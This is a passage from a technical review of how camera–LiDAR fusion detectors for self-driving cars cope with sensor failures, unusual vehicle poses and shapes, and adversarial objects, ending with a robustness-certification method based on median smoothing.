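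SARFusion, by Zhao and colleagues, processes each query in one of three branches, which use camera features, LiDAR features or both. A small network called a router computes a probability for each branch from the features around the reference point and a summary of the overall conditions, such as weather and time of day. The branch with the highest probability then computes both the box and the score. If this is the camera branch, the detector can in principle report a vehicle that has hardly any LiDAR points, but the camera's depth is less accurate.

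During training, the researchers degraded or removed one sensor's data and taught the router to choose the other. The resulting detector scored 69.2 mAP in simulated fog, compared with 61.4 for the best competitor. In clear conditions, routing and the summary of conditions together improved the score by only 0.4 points over a version with a single fusion branch.

A turned vehicle probably does not trigger a useful switch. Both sensors work perfectly, and the router has not been trained to treat an unusual heading as a sign that one of them is less reliable. It would most likely stay with the fusion branch, whose two inputs have both changed. A vehicle that moves far away could trigger a switch to the camera, since sparse LiDAR points are one of the signs the router can use, and the box may jump when the switch happens.

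*LiteFusion* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reverses the usual hierarchy by using LiDAR to assist a camera detector. It starts with BEVFormer, which uses only cameras, and converts the LiDAR points into a depth map from the camera's perspective and a map from above. Successive layers of the detector use this information to help judge depth. The camera network sets the box and the score, and the additions increase its size by only 1.1%. On nuScenes, they raised the accuracy of the larger version of BEVFormer from 41.9 to 62.3 mAP.

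### Redundancy in glare, rain and snow

The usual safety argument for fusion is that two sensors rarely fail together. If the camera and the LiDAR each miss the target in 1% of scenes, and their misses are independent, both miss it in one scene in 10,000. To get the full benefit, the detector must accept a vehicle that only one sensor has found.

Each sensor can compensate for many of the other's faults. Low sun can blind a camera while the LiDAR, which supplies its own light, still measures the car's shape. In rain, Liu and colleagues report 69.9 mAP for BEVFusion and 59.2 for CenterPoint, a LiDAR-only detector. They attribute the difference to the camera, which was less affected by the rain than the LiDAR was.

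A dirty or blocked lens should be another easy case, provided the detector recognises that the image is useless. CLOCs, for instance, would receive no 2D boxes and treat every LiDAR candidate as unconfirmed. Since most unconfirmed candidates in training were presumably false alarms, the scores of real cars might drop. *RAF* (Park, Jeong and Yoon, 2026) reports a similar problem. Adding a camera to detectors that already used LiDAR and radar helped in normal weather, but in bad weather the gains were small or negative. Snow and rain had covered parts of the lens and reduced the LiDAR and radar returns. The researchers then trained a network to estimate which parts of the image were usable and suppress the others, which improved on the detectors without a camera by up to 7.4 points.

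### Detectors without their LiDAR

Ren and colleagues tested redundancy directly by replacing the LiDAR features with zeros. The table gives mAP on the nuScenes validation scenes. FUTR3D is a query-based design that accepts any combination of sensors, and MetaBEV is designed to withstand sensor failures. LiteFusion-B and LiteFusion-L are the smaller and larger versions of one design.

| Detector | Camera and LiDAR | LiDAR missing |
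|---|---|---|
| BEVFusion | 68.5 | 0.5 |
| TransFusion | 66.3 | 11.6 |
| FUTR3D | 64.5 | 35.1 |
| MetaBEV | 68.0 | 39.0 |
| LiteFusion-B | 62.3 | 36.1 |
| LiteFusion-L | 67.8 | 39.2 |

Without LiDAR data, BEVFusion detected almost nothing, although its cameras still worked. A separately trained camera-only version reached 33.3 mAP, so the images contained useful information, but the fusion layers had never learned to work without the LiDAR. Having two sensors therefore does not ensure that a detector keeps working when one fails, even if its architecture allows either sensor to contribute a detection.

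FUTR3D, MetaBEV and LiteFusion did much better, but all of them still lost more than 40% of their score. Even LiteFusion-B, which was built from a camera-only detector, scored below that detector's 41.9, apparently because it had come to rely on LiDAR's extra depth information.

The figures for competing detectors deserve some caution because they come from researchers who were promoting their own. A complete loss of LiDAR data is also an extreme test. It provides little evidence about how a detector handles a single car with few points in an otherwise normal scan, where the fusion layers still receive the kind of input they were trained on.

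The table covers only the loss of LiDAR, but other results suggest that losing the camera would do less damage. BEVFusion's LiDAR-only version reached 87% of the fusion score, while its camera-only version reached half. In simulated strong sunlight, Zhao and colleagues report a drop from 68.5 to 64.4 for BEVFusion and from 66.4 to 55.1 for TransFusion. CenterPoint, which uses no camera, also lost about five points, so these drops do not isolate the effect of a failing camera. These detectors depend more on the LiDAR than on the camera, although a strong disturbance of the image can still lower their scores.

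### When one cause affects both sensors

Redundancy offers less protection when the target turns or moves, because both sensors still deliver accurate data and any error arises in the neural networks that interpret it. In safety engineering, a common cause is a single event that makes several supposedly independent parts fail, and a physical transformation of the target can be one. Detectors such as BEVFusion also train their camera and LiDAR branches on the same recorded drives, so a heading that is rare in the images is equally rare in the point clouds.

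Suppose that the target has an unusual heading in 1% of scenes, and that each branch misses it in half of those scenes but in only 0.5% of all others. Each branch's overall miss rate is still about 1%. Even if the two branches err independently within each group of scenes, both miss the target in about one scene in 400, which is 25 times the rate obtained by multiplying their overall miss rates.

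Defenders of fusion can reply that the same cause may produce different errors in the camera and LiDAR branches. A turn can put more LiDAR points on the target, so the LiDAR branch may work well on a view that the camera branch handles poorly. If the target moves and returns fewer LiDAR points, the dense camera image can compensate. Pang and colleagues found the largest gain from the camera at 40 to 50 m, the longest range they tested, and Liu and colleagues also report larger gains for distant objects.

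This reply is convincing for shifts and less certain for rotations, because both papers break down their results by distance but not by heading. In the invented example, the chance that both branches miss the target depends on how often they fail on the same turned vehicle. Both miss it in about one scene in 200 if they always fail together, and in about one in 40,000 if they never fail together on an unusual heading. Running the two branches separately on the same set of turned vehicles would show where a real detector lies between these extremes. Even in the favourable case, the camera in CLOCs can help only if the LiDAR branch has proposed a box that fits.

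## Failures under ordinary changes of pose, shape and distance

Several research groups have tested detectors on turned, stretched, damaged or unusually shaped vehicles that were not designed to deceive the sensors. Dong, Kang and colleagues ran the broadest of these tests in *Benchmarking Robustness of 3D Object Detection to Common Corruptions in Autonomous Driving* (2023). They applied 27 types of corruption, each at five levels of severity, to recordings from public datasets. Most imitate bad weather, faulty sensors or poor calibration, but four (rotation, scaling, shear and "moving object") change the vehicle itself in both the image and the point cloud.

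### How the benchmark alters a vehicle

Rotation turns each labelled object about its vertical axis, by at most 2° at the mildest level and 9° to 10° at the most severe. Scaling changes the object's dimensions by 4% to 20%. Shear slants the object. At the most severe level, a slant along the length of a 4.5 m car would raise one end 0.9 to 1.35 m relative to the other, a shape that almost no vehicle on the road has.

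The "Moving object" test imitates the smear that a fast vehicle leaves in a scan. It cuts the vehicle's points into three parts, pushes the last part forward by 20 to 60 cm and the middle part by half as much, and blurs the vehicle in the camera image. The KITTI scanner sweeps across a nearby car in about 5 milliseconds, so a 20 cm smear corresponds to a closing speed of 144 km/h, which oncoming traffic can reach. A 60 cm smear would require 432 km/h, so the stronger versions of the test are unrealistic for a single scan, although smears grow when software merges several scans.

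For rotation, scaling and shear, the software moves the recorded points inside the object's 3D box. It then calculates where the eight corners of the altered box land in the image and warps the picture of the car to match. This applies the same geometric change to both inputs but doesn't reveal any hidden surfaces. After a real 10° turn, the example car from earlier sections would appear 2.55 m wide from far behind, including 0.78 m of newly visible side that the edited car lacks.

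### Fusion detectors against single sensors

Dong and colleagues ran six LiDAR-only, three camera-only and two fusion detectors on KITTI-C, the version of the benchmark built on KITTI's validation scenes. The table gives average precision for cars of moderate difficulty at an IoU threshold of 0.7, averaged over the five severities. EPNet attaches image features to LiDAR points, much as MVX-Net does.

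| Detector | Sensors | Unaltered | Rotation | Scaling | Shear | Moving object |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SECOND | LiDAR | 81.59 | 76.84 | 73.11 | 41.64 | 52.69 |
| PV-RCNN | LiDAR | 84.39 | 79.93 | 76.81 | 47.72 | 54.60 |
| EPNet | both | 82.72 | 74.62 | 69.05 | 41.43 | 55.78 |
| FocalsConv | both | 85.88 | 77.76 | 69.48 | 45.77 | 49.14 |
| ImVoxelNet | camera | 11.49 | 2.57 | 0.33 | 1.33 | 5.93 |

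FocalsConv had the highest score on unaltered scenes but fell behind PV-RCNN, which uses no camera images, under all four changes. Both fusion detectors, FocalsConv and EPNet, lost about 8 points under rotation, while the six LiDAR-only detectors lost between 3 and 6. Under scaling, the fusion detectors lost 14 and 16 points and the LiDAR-only detectors lost between 5 and 9. Dong and colleagues conclude that LiDAR-only detectors do better when a corruption affects both inputs. In their table, however, EPNet had the highest score of any detector on moving objects.

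The camera-only scores suggest one reason for the larger losses. If a car 20 m away is 4% larger than expected, a camera detector can place it 0.77 m too near, which is almost the largest error that an IoU of 0.7 allows. But ImVoxelNet also lost most of its already low score under rotations of a few degrees, and geometry alone does not easily explain that. The cause may be that the warped images look unnatural. If so, part of the fusion detectors' disadvantage comes from the editing method and would not appear with a real car that had turned.

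The results on nuScenes-C, the version based on nuScenes, favour fusion. These scores are mAP over ten classes of object.

| Detector | Sensors | Unaltered | Rotation | Scaling | Shear | Moving object |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CenterPoint | LiDAR | 59.28 | 54.68 | 51.13 | 49.57 | 44.30 |
| FUTR3D | both | 64.17 | 59.64 | 56.79 | 55.42 | 45.43 |
| TransFusion | both | 66.38 | 63.36 | 64.13 | 62.32 | 51.01 |
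| BEVFusion | both | 68.45 | 65.13 | 64.57 | 60.72 | 51.63 |
| BEVFormer | camera | 41.65 | 33.97 | 17.64 | 24.71 | 20.22 |

All three fusion detectors scored higher than CenterPoint, the best LiDAR-only detector in the test, and their scores fell less than CenterPoint's under rotation, scaling and shear. Motion lowered their scores slightly more than CenterPoint's. The camera helped most when only the LiDAR data was corrupted. After the software deleted 30% to 70% of the LiDAR points in a patch of each object, CenterPoint's score fell by 10.9 points, while the fusion detectors' scores fell by between 2.3 and 5.0.

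Results on the two datasets differ partly because the detectors are different and partly because the datasets score boxes differently. On nuScenes, a box counts as correct if its centre is close enough to the true centre on the ground, whatever its yaw. In the yaw test by Tanaka and colleagues, mAP therefore stayed at 100 however large the yaw error. *Geometry-Aware Fisheye-LiDAR Fusion for Robust 3D Object Detection in Low-Overlap Setups* (2026) reports a similar effect in real detectors. Every fusion detector it compared on simulated scenes scored above 0.96 out of 1, yet BEVFusion's headings were visibly worse than the others'.

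KITTI's IoU threshold is stricter but still too lenient for this test. A predicted box that ignores a 10° turn but is otherwise correct has an IoU of 0.80 with the true box, so it passes. The rotation scores therefore measure whether a detector still finds a slightly turned vehicle, but barely measure whether its box turns with the vehicle.

None of the 27 corruptions moves a vehicle to a different distance. The closest is "density decrease", which deletes 6% to 30% of all LiDAR points and leaves the image unchanged. BEVFusion's score fell by only 0.7 points under this corruption. But moving the example car from 10 m to 15 m removes about 55% of its LiDAR points and also shrinks it in the image, so the small drop is weak evidence of how BEVFusion would handle a real change in distance.

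### Damaged and rare cars

Crash damage is hard to describe with a few numbers, but a simulator with realistic physics can produce it. In *3D-VField*, Lehner, Gasperini and colleagues (2021) used one to create CrashD, a dataset of 15,340 LiDAR scenes with 46,936 cars. They crashed ordinary cars and rare ones (old models and sports cars) from the front, rear and side at three intensities, then placed them 10 to 40 m from a simulated 64-beam LiDAR with the damage facing the sensor. They then repaired every car and scanned it again in the same place, so any difference between a detector's scores on the damaged and repaired cars comes from the damage.

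The researchers tested three LiDAR-only detectors trained on KITTI. The table gives average precision at an IoU threshold of 0.7.

| Detector | Ordinary, intact | Ordinary, damaged | Rare, intact | Rare, damaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointPillars | 65.20 | 43.67 | 34.14 | 22.48 |
| SECOND | 72.73 | 56.74 | 41.85 | 32.84 |
| Part-A² | 83.05 | 63.25 | 74.03 | 52.33 |

Damage lowered the detectors' scores by 16 to 22 points on ordinary cars. Unfamiliar car models had a larger effect than damage on PointPillars and SECOND, whose scores fell by about 31 points on intact rare cars. Part-A²'s score fell by only 9 points on these cars. Part-A² learns where each lidar point lies within the object, and Lehner and colleagues suggest that this directs it to parts such as wheels, which most cars share.

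Many of these failures are misplaced boxes. At the looser IoU threshold of 0.5, PointPillars scored 98.91 on ordinary intact cars, so it found nearly all of them but drew many of the boxes inaccurately. The evidence for damaged cars is indirect. Rescaling the KITTI cars in the training data to CrashD's average dimensions raised PointPillars' score on ordinary damaged cars from 43.67 to 72.59, so wrong box sizes must have caused a good part of the original shortfall. The paper also shows scenes in which PointPillars missed a rare car and a damaged car altogether.

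Training on altered scans can reduce the problem. Lehner and colleagues deformed cars in the training scans by sliding their points along the laser beams, which raised Part-A²'s score on ordinary damaged cars from 63.25 to 73.80. Their test set, CrashD, contains only cars on an empty car park and has no camera images. It therefore cannot show whether a camera would recognise a crumpled car by its lights or number plate, or have as much trouble as the LiDAR detector.

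### A search through plausible vehicle shapes

*Adv3D* (2023), from the self-driving company Waabi, tests how an unusual vehicle shape affects the whole driving system. The researchers rebuilt 100 real highway scenes of 20 seconds each in a simulator and replaced the nearest vehicle ahead. To keep the replacements realistic, they compressed a library of vehicle models, from small city cars to vans and pickup trucks, into a short list of numbers that control properties such as width and height. A search program then tried 100 combinations per scene and kept the one that most degraded detection, motion prediction and driving comfort combined. The researchers kept each number within the range found in the library, so most of the shapes could pass for production vehicles, though a few had flaws such as oblong wheels.

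Both driving systems in the study used only LiDAR. For the one that outputs boxes, average precision at an IoU of 0.5 fell from 88.2 to 80.1, and recall, the share of vehicles found, fell from 89.4% to 84.8%. In one scene, a short, wide truck caused low confidence scores and misses. In another, a tiny city car ahead led to a wrong box on a different vehicle behind the ego vehicle, and the ego vehicle then braked sharply. The system's average sideways acceleration rose from 0.194 to 0.265 m/s², which is still gentle. The study reports rougher driving but no collision rate.

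The effect depended on letting the ego vehicle react during the search for shapes. When the researchers searched with the ego vehicle repeating its recorded path, then tested the resulting shapes with the system in control, average precision stayed at 88.3. Tests on recorded data may therefore miss shapes that cause problems once the ego vehicle responds to them and sees the target from new positions.

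### Tests from 2026

The detectors above date from 2022 or earlier, and newer ones have higher scores. Research on robustness has mostly kept to weather and sensor faults, as did an earlier LiDAR-only benchmark, *Common Corruption Robustness of Point Cloud Detectors* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2022). *Multi-Modal Decouple and Recouple Network for Robust 3D Object Detection* (2026) covers snow, fog, blur, missing beams and similar faults in one or both sensors. In *Towards robust multimodal 3D object detection via visual foundation models*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) still use Dong and colleagues' 27 corruptions, and they also trained their image network to restore pictures damaged by the same types of corruption. Good scores therefore show that the detector can handle types of corruption used in its training, but are weaker evidence that it can handle unfamiliar ones.

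Ordinary driving recordings can also be used to test detectors on unusual shapes, because the nuScenes dataset labels some unusually shaped vehicles as separate classes. *MambaFusion* (2026) describes a fusion detector and reports its results by class.

| Class | Average precision | Average position error | Average heading error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 90.1 | 0.13 m | 3° |
| Bus | 76.2 | 0.21 m | 3° |
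| Truck | 69.8 | 0.25 m | 5° |
| Trailer | 49.3 | 0.35 m | 36° |
| Construction vehicle | 32.8 | 0.54 m | 39° |

(The angles are converted from radians.) Even in 2026, a detector that is excellent on cars does poorly on trailers and construction vehicles. Shape is probably only part of the reason, since these classes are also much rarer in the training data. The average heading error of 36° could also arise if the detector mistook the front for the back on one trailer in five and was exactly right on the rest. A reversed box covers the same space, so the mistake matters little for a parked trailer, but it can suggest that a moving trailer is about to drive the other way.

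### Recalls after collisions with towed and articulated vehicles

After detecting a vehicle, the software predicts where it will go, then plans a path around it. Two well-known recalls of driverless fleets whose cars carried both cameras and LiDAR concern the prediction step.

On 11 December 2023, a Waymo car in Phoenix hit a pickup truck that a tow truck was pulling backwards, at an angle across a traffic lane and the centre turn lane. The tow truck drove on, and a few minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. No passengers were on board and nobody was hurt. Unlike most moving vehicles, the pickup was not travelling in the direction it faced. When Waymo announced a software recall in February 2024, it said its cars had wrongly predicted the pickup's motion because the pickup and the tow truck faced different directions.

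Cruise, then the driverless-taxi company of General Motors, recalled its software in 2023 after one of its cars ran into the back of an articulated city bus in San Francisco on 23 March at about 16 km/h. Cruise stated that the car had detected the bus and braked, but too late. The rear half of the bus had blocked the car's view of the front half, yet the software kept predicting the motion of the whole bus from the front half. The failure was again in prediction, because the software's assumption about how the two halves move together did not hold for a bus that bends in the middle.

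Zoox recalled its robotaxi software in May 2025 after a crash with an ordinary car in Las Vegas the month before. The software had predicted that the car, which was emerging from a driveway, would continue into the robotaxi's path, but the car stopped. As in the earlier case, the robotaxi had detected the other vehicle but wrongly predicted its motion.

None of the three incidents is evidence of a missed detection, and the companies' accounts give no sign of a misplaced bounding box. Because the explanations come from the companies themselves, they could omit a heading error that contributed to a bad prediction. The Waymo and Cruise cases still matter for detection research because they show that when a vehicle is towed or articulated, the software must not only detect it but also determine which parts move together and in which direction.

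### The poses between the tested ones

Dong and colleagues' rotation test has five severity levels, which draw angles from 0° to 2°, 3° to 4°, 5° to 6°, 7° to 8° and 9° to 10° in either direction, so it never includes a car turned by 2.5° or 6.5°. Each car appears at only five new headings. The published score averages over thousands of cars, so a loss of 8 points could mean that most cars became slightly harder to detect or that a few were no longer detected.

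Random sampling can be used to estimate how common failures are. Suppose a detector finds a car at all of 300 headings drawn at random from a 60° range. We can then say with 95% confidence that it fails on less than about 1% of that range. But 1% of the range is 0.6°, and the detector could fail at every heading within a gap that wide. A car turning at 20° per second crosses the gap in 0.03 seconds, which is less than the time between two LiDAR scans, and the tracker would fill in any missed detection. A parked car, or a pickup on a tow truck, can stay at an angle inside the gap for minutes.

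Adv3D reports a test, in one scene, of all 746 vehicles in its shape library. The most harmful one reduced average precision from 98.7 to 52.7. A search that could also choose shapes between those in the library reached 50.3 after 100 attempts, so testing every vehicle in the library did not find the lowest detection score. The difference is small, however, and both methods looked for the worst combined effect on the driving system, not on detection alone.

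A finer grid, such as Huang and colleagues' steps of 0.01°, narrows the gaps between tested angles but does not eliminate them, because the LiDAR data and the network's output can both change abruptly within a single step. Ruling out a failure within a step requires a proven limit on how much the confidence score and the box can change between neighbouring angles, which successful tests cannot provide, however many are run.

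## Objects shaped to mislead both sensors

Waabi's Adv3D searched for harmful vehicle shapes, mostly among those that resemble production cars. An attacker can search much more widely, for any object that looks harmless to people but that the detector misses. Such objects, which researchers call adversarial, severely test the idea that two sensors rarely fail together.

### One shape, two changed inputs

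Many engineers regard fusion as a defence against attacks, because a second sensor can still report an obstacle when an attacker deceives the first. Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, set out to test this belief. They point out that earlier attacks worked on one sensor at a time. A sticker, for example, changes the colours in the image but hardly affects the distances that the LiDAR measures. (False laser returns, which an attacker beams into the LiDAR, are a different threat, because they do not alter the target.)

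Changing an object's shape affects the data from both sensors. If a patch of its surface 7 m ahead moves 3 cm towards the ego vehicle, the distance measured by the LiDAR shrinks by 3 cm. The same movement sideways shifts the patch by about three pixels in the image from a camera with a focal length of 720 pixels. Tilting the patch also changes how it reflects light. Both sensors record the new shape correctly, so comparing their raw data gives no warning. The shape is a single cause of detection failure with both sensors, as a turn of the vehicle can be, but here someone has chosen it for that effect.

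### Searching for the shape

Cao and colleagues began with a digital model of an ordinary object and let an optimisation program adjust its surface. In simplified form, the program looks for

the shape S, close to S₀, that minimises the average of C(S) + L(S).

S₀ is the ordinary object, and C and L are the altered object's detection scores in a simulated camera image and a simulated LiDAR scan. The scores are averaged over different positions of the object relative to the ego vehicle, so that the shape still evades detection as the vehicle approaches. The shape must stay close to S₀ to remain plausible, and the researchers also required that a 3D printer could make it. Both scores have to fall because the driving software might rely on either sensor.

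The program must calculate how each small change of shape affects the scores, so the researchers assumed that the attacker knows the neural networks completely. This assumption is realistic for open-source software, but an attacker would have to reverse-engineer a commercial system.

Optimised deformations hid a traffic cone from both networks in every scene, while random deformations of similar average size did so in only 8%. A genetic algorithm, which breeds variants without calculating how each change affects the scores, reached only 9% after trying twice as many shapes. Testing these networks with random dents would have greatly understated the worst-case risk. In a survey of 105 people, participants generally considered the optimised cone as innocent as the original.

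### From simulated scenes to a real road

The tests used perception networks from Baidu's Apollo and from Autoware.AI, two open-source driving systems. Both run separate camera and LiDAR networks and combine the results with hand-written rules, which is a form of late fusion. CLOCs also uses late fusion, but combines the results with a neural network. The two LiDAR networks and two camera networks could be paired in four ways.

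Cao and colleagues inserted a traffic cone, a bench and a child's toy car into KITTI scenes, 7 m ahead of the ego vehicle. For each object, they used 100 scenes in which the networks detected the unaltered version. An attack counted as successful only if the camera network and the LiDAR network both missed the altered object, leaving no detections for a fusion rule to combine. Attacks with the cone and the bench succeeded in every scene. Attacks with the toy car succeeded in 91% to 97% of scenes, with the lowest rate against the newest pair of Apollo networks. Toy cars optimised against one pair of networks also worked against the others about 75% of the time.

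The researchers avoided full-size cars because objects that large are hard to 3D-print. The success rate of over 90% therefore applies to small objects, which return fewer LiDAR points than a car at the same distance.

The physical trials were more limited. Early in the project, the researchers drove a real vehicle with a 64-beam LiDAR around a printed cube. Apollo's older LiDAR network detected an ordinary cube in 84 of 99 scans and the adversarial one in 1 of 108. The researchers lost access to the vehicle before they could test the camera in the same way, and they tested both sensors together on a miniature road in the laboratory, with a cone less than a sixth of normal size. The newest Apollo networks detected the ordinary cone at 19 of 20 positions, and both missed the adversarial cone at 18 of the 20.

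The researchers connected Apollo to a driving simulator to test whether missing a cone leads to a collision. At 30 km/h, the simulated car stopped for the ordinary cone in all 100 runs and hit the adversarial one in all 100. Both networks missed the adversarial cone in every frame, so object tracking had no earlier detection to use. The 100 runs used the same road and cone with only slight variations, so they demonstrate the attack's reliability in just one situation. The researchers did not repeat the experiment with a real autonomous vehicle because of cost and safety concerns.

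### An object on another vehicle's roof

Tu, Li and colleagues studied a case closer to that of a missed vehicle ahead in *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Multi-Sensor Perception Systems in Self Driving* (2021). They placed a simulated object on the roof of another vehicle to try to make the detector miss that vehicle. Their fusion detector, MMF, is a neural network that projects image features into 3D and merges them with LiDAR features. They optimised the object's colours as well as its shape, and used a single object for all the vehicles in a dataset. They tested 12,284 vehicles from KITTI and 77,818 from XENITH, a dataset recorded in North American cities.

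The table gives the share of previously detected vehicles that the detector no longer found. To separate the two sensors' contributions, the researchers optimised some objects against only one branch of the detector, although these objects still appeared in both inputs.

| Detector | Object optimised against | Vehicles lost, KITTI | Vehicles lost, XENITH |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiDAR only | LiDAR | 31.9% | 23.8% |
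| Camera and LiDAR | nothing (random object) | 5.7% | 5.1% |
| Camera and LiDAR | LiDAR branch | 8.0% | 9.5% |
| Camera and LiDAR | camera branch | 26.1% | 42.8% |
| Camera and LiDAR | both branches | 32.8% | 43.2% |

Most of the failures came from the camera features. Adding a camera made the detector much harder to fool through the LiDAR, but fooling it through the image was easier. On XENITH, the fusion detector was considerably more vulnerable than the LiDAR-only one, while on KITTI the two were about equal. The experiment does not show how much of the camera's weakness is due to shape, because the object's colours changed too. Some of the vehicles counted as lost may have been detected but misplaced, since a box counted only if its IoU exceeded 0.7.

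The attack is far less effective on a dataset it was not optimised for, though it still hides many more vehicles than random objects do. An object developed on KITTI hid 14.2% of the vehicles in XENITH, and one developed on XENITH hid 12.6% of those in KITTI.

The object also made the detector report vehicles that did not exist, often far away. A pixel showing the roof object and a LiDAR point far behind it can lie on almost the same line of sight. If the fusion step links them, it assigns the object's misleading image features to the distant point. Tu and colleagues give two reasons why this happens. Image features draw on neighbouring pixels, so the object's influence extends beyond its outline. The LiDAR also records many points slightly before or after the camera takes its image, and an error of a few pixels is enough to link a point to the wrong part of the image.

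The researchers then retrained the detector on scenes that contained adversarial objects, a method called adversarial training, and added layers that smooth out noise in the image features. On XENITH, the share of lost vehicles fell from 43.2% to 3.6%, while average precision on ordinary scenes dropped by only 0.7 points. The share of attacks that produced at least one false detection fell less, from 11.8% to 7.5%, probably because retraining does not correct the faulty links between pixels and LiDAR points.

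### Newer detectors and the shortage of road tests

Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026) reviewed 48 peer-reviewed studies, published between 2019 and 2025, of attacks on autonomous vehicles' perception. Only seven studies tested attacks on systems that fuse several sensors. Only 15 included real-world tests, and few of those covered varied weather or light. Most of the evidence comes from simulators and recorded datasets such as KITTI. The review also found that papers often recommend fusion as a remedy for attacks on one sensor without testing whether it works.

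Khan and colleagues compare attacks, not detectors, so only individual experiments can show whether newer fusion designs do better. In *Fusion is Not Enough*, Cheng, Choi and colleagues (2023) used printed patterns to attack six more recent fusion detectors through the camera alone. A pattern attached to the target reduced its average confidence score from 0.728 to 0.156, and the attack worked on every detector. A pattern on the road surface, however, made one detector lose nearby objects, while another, DeepInteraction, still detected everything in the same scene.

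Modern detectors often combine the latest LiDAR scan with nine or ten earlier ones, which can preserve evidence of an object even if the latest data hide it. To account for this, Cui, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *AdvMTO*, simulated how a stationary traffic cone altered to affect both sensors would appear in all of those scans as the ego vehicle moved. They report that the altered cones were harder for BEVFusion, DeepInteraction and the camera-only BEVFormer to detect, so combining several scans does not by itself prevent the attack. However, the tests used cones rather than vehicles and relied on recorded scenes from nuScenes.

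Newer detectors are therefore also vulnerable. The studies use different objects and measures of success, so they cannot show whether detectors have become more or less vulnerable since 2021. None tested a real autonomous car with a full-size vehicle whose shape had been altered.

A missed detection also does not necessarily lead to an accident. In *SoK*, a separate review of 121 papers, Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) stress that an error must persist through fusion, tracking and planning before it changes how the vehicle drives. Errors did change the driving in the simulated Apollo collisions, but most of the percentages above measure only detection.

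### Defences and the adaptive attacker

Cao and colleagues tried several defences against their own attack. Four filter the image and the point cloud before the networks process them, for instance by smoothing or compressing the data. The best filter reduced the attack's success rate with the adversarial cone from 100% to 66% without making an ordinary cone harder to detect. Retraining a camera network with adversarial examples reduced the success rate with the bench to 69%. A simplified form of adversarial training left the attack's success rate at 95%. It helped much less than the method Tu and colleagues used, possibly because the training examples were too weak.

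Even these modest gains may be overstated, because researchers usually test a defence by running an existing attack against it. An attacker who knows about the defence can search for a shape that defeats both the filter and the networks, which security researchers call an adaptive attack. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that adaptive attacks can defeat all four kinds of filter, but they left that test to future work. Tu and colleagues similarly warn that adversarial training prepares a detector for the kind of attack used in training and may not help against others.

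More sensors could make it harder to find a shape that misleads them all. Cao and colleagues suggest adding a radar, or cameras and LiDARs at different positions on the vehicle. They did not test this, and an object's shape also affects radar echoes. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (2026) examined five designs that combine a camera with radar. Moderate disturbances to the camera image still caused severe losses in performance, so the radar did not reliably compensate for them.

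The adaptive-attack objection is the usual argument for certificates, which are proofs of robustness. If a proof's assumptions hold, no attack within its range can succeed, however much the attacker knows. Cao and colleagues saw promise in such proofs but did not test them. In 2021 the available methods dealt with small changes to pixel values, and extending them to 3D objects was an open problem.

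### Shapes outside the certified range

The method of Huang and colleagues solves part of that problem, for rotation and shift, but an adversarial object changes the car's shape. A certificate for a car at every angle up to 30° assumes that the shape stays the same, so it no longer applies once somebody puts an object on the roof. A new certificate could cover the car with that object at every angle, but the attacker could then choose a different object.

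Extending the range to arbitrary shapes is far harder than extending it to larger angles, because a freely deformable surface can have hundreds of parameters. If ten values per parameter were enough, a method that checks a grid would need ten points for one parameter, 1,000 for three and 10¹⁰⁰ for a hundred. A short list of shape parameters, like the one Adv3D uses for vehicles, would be more manageable, but an attacker has no reason to use only the shapes those parameters can describe.

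The argument that certificates are needed because attackers adapt is therefore strongest for arbitrary shapes, which current certificates do not cover. It applies less strongly to rotation and shift, though someone could deliberately park a car at the angle a detector handles worst. Most drivers who turn or move away are not trying to deceive a detector, and in those cases the reason for a certificate is that the detector could fail at poses between the ones tested.

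## Computing a guarantee for every rotation or shift in a range

Huang and colleagues use a method called COMMIT to cover the rotations and shifts between the tested ones. They first modify the detector so that a small change in input can cause only a limited change in output. They then measure how much the image and the point cloud change between neighboring poses on a fine grid, and calculate how far the confidence score can fall between grid points.

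### What the certificate has to prove

A threat model states what an attacker can do. Here the attacker chooses a single number z, the target's angle or distance, from a permitted range S. For rotations, S runs from −30° to 30°, and for shifts from 10 m to 15 m. If x is the original image and p the original point cloud, the detector receives

T_x(x, z)  and  T_p(p, z),

where T_x and T_p stand for the simulator's two outputs, the changed image and the changed point cloud. Both use the same z, so the attacker cannot show the camera a car at 10° and the LiDAR a car at 20°. Nor can they repaint or reshape the car.

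For each scene, the researchers try to prove two claims:

- Detection: for every z in S, the confidence score is at least η, usually 0.8.
- IoU: for every z in S, the predicted box has an IoU with the true box of at least v, for example 0.5.

A detector returns a list of boxes, so the researchers take the highest confidence of any box labelled as a vehicle as a single score. This score does not depend on where the box is, so a confident box on a different car would also count. Only the two claims together show that the detector has found the target.

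### A median over noisy copies

The score of an ordinary neural network can jump when its input barely changes. *Detection as Regression* (Chiang, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) introduced median smoothing to address this in detectors that draw 2D boxes on images. The method adds different random noise to many copies of the input, runs the detector on each copy and reports the median result. Two nearly identical inputs produce nearly the same collection of noisy copies, so the share of copies that score below any given value changes only gradually as the input changes.

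COMMIT uses a separate noise level for each sensor. It adds a random number from a normal distribution to every pixel value, with standard deviation σ_x, and to every coordinate of every LiDAR point, with standard deviation σ_p. Pixel values and distances have different units, so the same number need not suit both. In the experiments, however, Huang and colleagues set both standard deviations to 0.25 for rotations and 0.5 for shifts.

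The researchers retrained the detectors on noisy data because the noise is large. If the coordinates are in metres, a σ_p of 0.5 typically displaces a point by almost 0.9 m, half the width of a car.

To define the smoothed score, let g(x, p) be the detector's score, and let e_x and e_p be the random noise for the image and the point cloud. For a fraction q between 0 and 1,

h_q(x, p) = the largest y for which Pr[g(x + e_x, p + e_p) ≤ y] ≤ q.

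Strictly, h_q is the supremum of these values, because a largest one may not exist. With q = 0.5, h_q is the median, which the smoothed detector reports. With q = 0.31, it is the 31st percentile, the score that about 31% of the noisy copies fall below. The certificate applies only to the smoothed detector, not the original one.

### How far the median can fall

Suppose we know the noisy scores at one pose, α, and want to know how low the median could be at a nearby pose z. We first need the distance between the two sets of inputs:

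d = √( ‖T_x(x, z) − T_x(x, α)‖² / σ_x²  +  ‖T_p(p, z) − T_p(p, α)‖² / σ_p² ).

The bars stand for Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of squared differences. For the point cloud, this compares the two scans point by point. Dividing by σ_x and σ_p expresses both changes in units of noise, so the formula can combine them.

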